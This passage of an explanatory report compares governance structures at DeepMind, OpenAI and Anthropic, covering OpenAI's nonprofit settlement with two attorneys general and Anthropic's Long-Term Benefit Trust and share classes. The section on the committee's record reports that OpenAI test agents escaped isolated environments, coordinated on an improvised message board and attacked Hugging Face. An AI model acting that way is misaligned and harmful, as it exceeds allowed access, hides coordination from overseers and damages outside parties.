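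Funding is another difference. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their growth from their own cash, whereas OpenAI relies heavily on outside investors.

### The American tax limit

An American founder who wanted to copy Carlsberg would face a tax rule that Congress passed in 1969. Under section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the holdings of its major donors, their families and its managers count toward the limit. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that is given more than the limit normally has five years to dispose of the excess. If it keeps the stock, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess's value each year, and eventually 200%.

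Since 2018 a foundation has been able to own all of a company's voting stock if it did not buy the stock, the company pays it all net profits beyond a reasonable reserve, and the donor's family does not run the business. This arrangement works for a company without outside investors, but an AI developer that needs billions of dollars has to offer investors a share of the profits.

The limit covers private foundations, which are mostly charities funded by one person, family or company. Other bodies can avoid it. A trust that supports a school controls the Hershey chocolate company with roughly 80% of the votes, and tax law does not treat schools as private foundations. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave the voting shares to a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries, and the other shares to a type of nonprofit that the limit does not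 cover.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. One idea was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use.

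Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. He also said that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google could appoint and replace those executives, so the board gave outsiders no control.

DeepMind was in a much weaker position than Ben & Jerry's had been. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board as a condition of the sale, while Unilever still wanted to buy it. By the time DeepMind's talks failed, Google had owned the company for seven years and was paying for its research. Making DeepMind a nonprofit would have required Google to give up some or all of its control, and perhaps its claim on future profits, while presumably still supplying the money and computers. The founders' main leverage was that they and their researchers could leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind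 with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made a later separation even harder.

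## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control, on terms set by two attorneys general

DeepMind's founders asked for an independent structure after Google had bought the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created its own for-profit business four years later, so the nonprofit controlled the business from the start. Investors later wanted to reduce that control, and charity law gave two state attorneys general a say in how much of it the nonprofit could give up.

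### Why attorneys general supervise charities

A charity must use its property for its stated purpose. It has no stockholders, and its directors may not use its assets to enrich themselves or their friends. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan any role in "developing commercial products or equipment", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. OpenAI's plans changed, and it reported the changes on its tax returns. A charity may change its plans, but its activities must still advance its mission. OpenAI had also pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

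A charity may own a business and may sell it if it gets a fair price and keeps the proceeds for its purpose. In OpenAI's case, a fair price was hard to determine. A bank could at least roughly value the nonprofit's claim on future profits, but the nonprofit also controlled a company that might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so control of the company may be worth more to the mission than any sum of money.

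If an ordinary company's directors misuse its property, stockholders can sue. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't, because they are too numerous and too loosely defined, and OpenAI's beneficiaries include everyone alive. The law therefore relies mainly on state attorneys general to enforce a charity's obligations. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in California, even those of charities incorporated elsewhere.

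The two attorneys general have many other duties, and their states may have interests of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The first term of California's 2025 settlement with OpenAI keeps the company's headquarters in the state, which benefits California much more than the rest of humanity.

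### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's six directors had full legal control of the business. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion without getting a board seat, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned as president that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news shortly before the public did.

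On Saturday investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices. The directors did not give a more detailed reason.

Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

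By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal on Friday.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

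Nobody had to challenge the dismissal in court. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff were free to leave together. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a license to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company by hiring the staff. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

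A board that dismissed a chief executive for a serious, well-documented safety failure might not fail in the same way. The 2023 directors never made such a case to the staff, and some employees might have supported them if they had.

### How OpenAI came to settle

OpenAI's for-profit business originally capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment in Microsoft's case, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company without caps. That December OpenAI proposed a conversion that would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no control over the business.

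Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the plan, and coordinated with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports of suicides linked to chatbots. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*, they told the board that OpenAI had to avoid harming people before it could claim to benefit them. They approved a revised plan in late October 2025.

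A coalition of critics compared the old structure, the first proposal and the result in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
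| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |

### What the foundation can do

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware's are nearly the same. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors of the for-profit business, a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. The foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company or its material assets, and almost any new stock with voting rights for directors. The foundation's board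 appoints its own members, so investors have no vote on who sits on it.

The foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors. Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove a director, although stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor it, or about 85% if the foundation's stake is 22%. The foundation would also appoint the replacement, so the threat is fairly weak unless investors are almost unanimous and very persistent.

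On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against other interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security issues, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The settlement counts whatever the Safety and Security Committee does as "safety and security issues" but does not otherwise define the term. It is unclear, for example, whether a military contract would count.

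That committee belongs to the foundation's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models". It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right", in the settlement's words. The contract is not public, though the attorney general receives a copy and any material amendments. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend all company board meetings.

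OpenAI must also keep the attorneys general informed. The foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move out of California. It must give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but no minimum period applies. Senior company staff meet with his office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's board committees are available to it twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

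Bonta has to persuade a court to stop any change he objects to, because these terms give him no veto, and 21 days is a short time to prepare a case about a company of this size. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense. Disputes about the settlement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The foundation's board could, however, give up the foundation's Class N stock and, with it, most of the foundation's rights over the company. Bonta or Jennings could then sue the directors for breaching their duty to the mission.

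### What critics wanted instead

Many critics thought OpenAI had no right to restructure on terms like these. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI answered in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, urging them to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal powers.

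Others thought the nonprofit was selling too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the old caps, and those profits might account for most of OpenAI's value if AGI makes the company worth many trillions of dollars.

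OpenAI's partial answer is a warrant that gives the foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a total value of $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion for the foundation to receive them. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation would get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain also worry that the warrant rewards the foundation for speed, when its committee may need to slow the company down.

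The coalition wanted the mission to take priority over profit in every decision where the two might conflict, including lobbying. It still considered the settlement a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

OpenAI's case for the deal is mostly about money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) writes that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Those resources are much larger than before. The nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it gave out $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor also calls the arrangement the strongest form of mission-focused governance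 in the industry, but whether that is true depends on how the foundation uses its powers.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has some effect comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays at other times. He said nobody had pushed back.

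This is encouraging, but it is one insider's account. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the reasons for the delays and their dates are unknown. The committee existed before the settlement, so some of the delays may predate its current powers. It is also unknown how long the delays lasted, whether they cost the company anything, or whether the committee has ever refused a release that management badly wanted. Delaying a model is much less provocative than dismissing a popular chief executive, which may be why the committee did not meet the kind of resistance that defeated the board in 2023.

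The committee faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models in supposedly isolated environments. Agents running on these models found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstruct the warnings from OpenAI's own disclosures and an outside investigation:

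- From May 12 the agents exchanged messages on an improvised board. Some staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

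Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because these models caused the damage before release. Its authority also covers how models are developed, so it could have ordered better monitoring or a pause in testing, but only if it had known there was a problem.

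The settlement is weak on this point. It entitles the committee's chair to the information the company's board receives, including on safety, but this does not help if management does not tell the board about a problem. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. The foundation could demand staff, since the settlement obliges the company to provide reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree.

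Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This suggests that he does not see the nonprofit mainly as an overseer.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", published technical and independent reports, and promised more isolated test environments and stronger monitoring. In August it slowed some training because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for this, but points out that it was writing the safeguards for such models only after it had one.

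### Two boards with nearly the same members

For most of the first year after the settlement, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The settlement required a second such director by late October 2026, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9. That left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement.

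These nine directors supervise themselves. As foundation directors they must be loyal to the mission alone and can dismiss company directors who neglect it, while on the company's board they balance the mission against stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security. OpenAI has to train them in the difference every year, but the company's own compliance officer helps give the training. The overlap does mean that they know more about the business than outsiders would, and it could help the foundation act quickly in an emergency.

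Some directors also have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras stock. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

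The review's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. The word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in a tax filing, as The Conversation reported, but the legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The settlement keeps that wording in force.

OpenAI had not published its first report on the mission by September 2026. The report was due around the end of October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack.

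### What Musk's case left open

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, which ended the case in OpenAI's favor.

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's early promises legally bound it to remain a nonprofit project, or whether creating and later restructuring the for-profit business broke those promises. It also did not decide how far a donor can enforce a charity's purpose. The law usually treats a gift to charity as final, so donors have trouble suing unless they attached conditions. Neither attorney general was a party, and the verdict does not limit what they can do. In California the attorney general generally has ten years to bring a claim over misused charitable assets, so Musk's delay does not count against Bonta.

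The trial still made OpenAI's governance more visible. Kolter and Taylor testified under oath, and the documents revealed many of the directors' business interests. Bonta's regular meetings with the company may have produced equally useful information, but none of it is public.

### California's suit of November 2026

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sued the foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed its role. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company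 of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of these incidents.

One of the suit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. Neither is for breach of the settlement or of charity law, and Bonta could have brought either against a developer that had never been a charity.

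He may have chosen this for practical reasons. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what the directors considered, and they may never have discussed the tests. A nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI created, regardless of what its directors were thinking. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties, whereas the settlement has no schedule of fines.

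The penalties themselves could be small. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. Anything the foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

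A court order would matter more. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. The lawsuit would then give Bonta some of the information and safeguards that the settlement was meant to secure.

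OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. No court has ruled on the allegations.

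### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, Stan reported (*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain expected the listing in 2027 or sooner.

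The foundation's right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock, so a listing would not by itself end it. A listing might make directors harder for investors to remove, because removal would need a large majority of the other votes and many small stockholders never vote. A listed company must also publish its charter and material contracts, which could show what the committee's approval right covers.

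The danger is that OpenAI rewrites its share classes or the committee's contract to make the stock more attractive. Any material reduction in the foundation's Class N rights would need the foundation's consent, and Bonta would get 21 days' notice, but most of the directors giving that consent would also be directors of the company asking for it. In May 2026 a coalition that included the Economic Security Project asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any listing, and to check whether the foundation's board was independent enough to protect them.

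A listing would also make the financial cost of the foundation's caution visible every day. By September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $2 billion, twice what it had pledged to give away in a year. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by selling ordinary shares and keeping the Class N stock. Its grants would then depend less on OpenAI's share price, and it would still appoint the directors.

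## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had investors from the start. In 2023 it gave a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a growing number of its directors. Anthropic and its lawyers wrote the terms, including the conditions under which other people can override the trust. Charity law did not require the arrangement, and no attorney general negotiated it.

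### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal creates for people outside it. Customers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but the victim of a cyberattack that a model made easier has no contract with the developer to negotiate. Being a public benefit corporation did not solve this, because stockholders still elected the directors and were the only people who could sue them.

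Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial interest. It expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on rare decisions with very large consequences. For example, the trust could make sure managers have good reasons to test new models for catastrophic risks, not just to be first to market.

The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first investors agreed to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers and executives looked for weaknesses in the plan. When Anthropic closed a funding round in May 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust owns.

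Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust's legal form as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue a careless trustee. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so Delaware law lets the agreement that creates it give others the right to enforce it. At Anthropic, that right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

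The trust has the same purpose as the company. Trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit with the interests of the people it affects and with its mission, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees' duty to protect profit as well may be why Anthropic did not choose a charitable trust.

If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trust had elected, the trust could ask the Court of Chancery to settle the matter, because section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute lets any stockholder do so. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no right as clear as this.

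Five voting trustees run the trust, and none of them may have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

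Apart from electing and removing directors, the trust has fairly modest powers. It advises management and receives advance notice of certain major actions. Under the 2024 charter, it got five days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the votes. Its published powers do not include a veto over model releases. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

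### How the trust gained and used its seats

The charter phased in the trust's power over the board. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024, and three from a "final phase-in date". The charter set that date at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis from the website AI Lab Watch, and the readers' comments beneath it put the final phase-in date in November 2024.

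| Date | Directors the trust could elect | Director it elected |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | One of five | None |
| May 2024 | One of five | Jay Kreps, a software executive |
| July 2024 | Two of five | None |
| November 2024 | Three of five | None |
| May 2025 | A majority | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | A majority | Chris Liddell, a former White House official |
| April 2026 | A majority | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis |

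Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. The other three of the seven directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

The trust therefore waited well over a year to appoint the board majority it was entitled to. Its first appointment was also late, since Anthropic had planned it for the autumn of 2023. The trustees may simply have been careful, and the right to a seat was valuable even while the seat was empty. But the founders and investors had more votes on the board in the meantime, while Anthropic grew enormously.

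The trust was also slow to fill its own vacancies. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, left the trust in December 2023. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. Later that year, AI Lab Watch noted that the trust had replaced neither of them.

By July 2026 the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee left, according to the names in NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined on October 21, 2026 (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*)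 and filled one of two vacancies (UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*), which left one of the five seats empty.

None of these four has spent a career on AI safety, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have to choose directors who would recognize a serious danger and act on it, and someone who knows the field would probably do that better. Their lack of a safety background may not matter much in ordinary times, because they do not have to evaluate models themselves.

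### Who could override the trust before the listing

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it. The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make the change without the trustees' consent.

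For nearly a year Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority. In May 2024 AI Lab Watch argued, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that stockholders might therefore control the trust in practice. Amazon and Google had invested heavily, and a few large investors might easily reach the threshold. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked for fear of losing their powers. AI Lab Watch also found the secrecy suspicious, reasoning that Anthropic could easily publish the percentage and so was most likely withholding it because it would look bad.

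AI Lab Watch then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, and the numbers were higher than this argument suggested. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways for stockholders to approve a change to the trust's rights:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting stock, without the trust's | 75% | 85% |
| Or separate votes of three groups: | | |
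| Founders | A majority | 75% |
| First-round (Series A) investors | A majority | 50% |
| Later investors with voting stock | A majority | 75% |

Investors would have found it very hard to meet the later thresholds without the founders' votes. Just before the listing, each founder held 3.6% to 3.7% of the Class A stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. Together the seven held about a quarter of it, enough to block a vote that required 85%. The separate votes required 75% of the founders' stock, and since their stakes were nearly equal, at least six of the seven had to agree. Amazon and Google, the investors AI Lab Watch had worried about, held only non-voting stock by the listing.

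A charter amendment also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had filled three seats, an amendment to weaken it would have needed votes from at least two directors the trust had chosen, and the trust could have replaced them before the vote. But this protection depended on the trust filling its seats, and for about a year Kreps was the only director it had chosen.

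The analyst later called the thresholds "super reasonable". The analyst had feared that the company's right to enforce the trust was a way to subvert it, but heard from an independent person that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The complaint about secrecy was stronger, because the trust agreement, a separate document with its own rules on enforcement and amendment, was still private, and outsiders could not rule out an easier way to change the trust.

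Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that the trust was an experiment. A new institution may have serious faults, and its trustees might be the least willing to admit them. Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but also wanted a way to correct mistakes. It raised the thresholds over time because it expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience, and because its technology would become more dangerous. This is a good reason to have an override, but it does not explain why the public had to learn the thresholds from an outsider who requested the charter from a state office.

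### The five share classes after the listing

The November 2026 listing changed who holds the rest of the power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
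| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders formed (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of ordinary votes can grow. This does not dilute the founders' vote, because the charter fixes Class F at 50.1% of the total regardless of how much of the company they own. They therefore cannot lose their majority by selling stock or issuing more to others, as founders with ten votes per share can.

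The founders had reason to want Class F because, without it, outside investors could have outvoted all seven of them soon after the listing. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*).

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Any four of the seven founders can therefore cast 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder also has about 1.6% through their own Class A shares, so all seven voting together have roughly 61%.

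General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Under the 2023 design, later investors had the right to elect one director. The founders can now outvote them for every seat the trust does not fill, so the listing reduced the investors' control of the board more than the trust's. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure makes an unwanted takeover harder and has no direct precedent among public companies.

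The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust chose both members of the safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell.

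The founders lose their majority if too many of them leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E stock for nothing. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

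Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. It would still elect most of the directors, and many scattered ordinary stockholders would presumably elect the rest.

### Who can override the trust now

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Class E presumably exists partly to allow this, since all it gives employees is a vote on a short list of matters.

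The override formalizes the kind of alliance between founders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman back, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could use their votes. Many of them hold a lot of stock, so they are also superstakeholders with a financial reason to resist the trust. But the founders apparently cannot use the override alone, so employees who agreed with the trust could protect it by refusing to join them.

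Fried and Reiter expect few companies to accept guardians whom investors cannot remove, and they think the override is what makes Anthropic's arrangement workable. It gives investors some protection against a disastrous decision but still allows the trustees to resist ordinary pressure for higher profits.

Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that some override is needed, but they had investors in mind. Since the listing, public investors have not had enough votes to defeat the founders in any general vote, and they bought the stock anyway. Investors seem willing to accept guardians they cannot remove by themselves, at least when a company is growing this fast. They may have trusted the founders to protect the value of the stock, or thought a serious clash with the trust too unlikely to affect the price.

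The Class T stock could also disappear or pass to someone else. According to The Standard, Anthropic says it planned for this to keep some flexibility if circumstances change. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. That is a weak safeguard, because the new holder could choose directors who gave the public benefit very little weight, and the law would probably protect those directors.

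### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that customers badly want, and late tests suggest it could help people attack power grids. The four directors the trust chose want three more months of work on safeguards. The founders think this is excessive and that a rival will release something similar within weeks.

If Razavi sided with the Amodeis, the trust's four directors would win a board vote by four to three, and a single defection would reverse the result. The trust cannot tell its directors how to vote, but it could remove one who defected and elect another. It would need to have a replacement ready, because it has usually taken months to find a director.

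Their legal position would be strong because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned buyers of its stock that it might delay or give up opportunities for its mission. A stockholder who sued over three months of lost sales would probably fail.

If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the four directors, but not the trust itself, could dismiss him as chief executive. He would stay on the board as long as the founders wanted him to, because they control the vote for his seat.

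The founders could not remove the four directors without cause, because only the holder of Class T can do that. They also could not start an ordinary charter amendment, because Delaware law requires the board to propose it and they have three of the seven votes. They would have to persuade the employees to join them in overriding the trust. A listed company usually needs at least several weeks to organize a stockholder vote, so a three-month delay might be mostly over before the founders could end it.

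Anthropic's founders could also threaten to leave and take the staff with them, though they would have more to lose than Altman did. If five of them left Founder LLC and stayed away, their Class F share would become worthless about 18 months later, and the trust would have no comparable rival. The threat could still work, because the company might not survive 18 months without its leaders and researchers.

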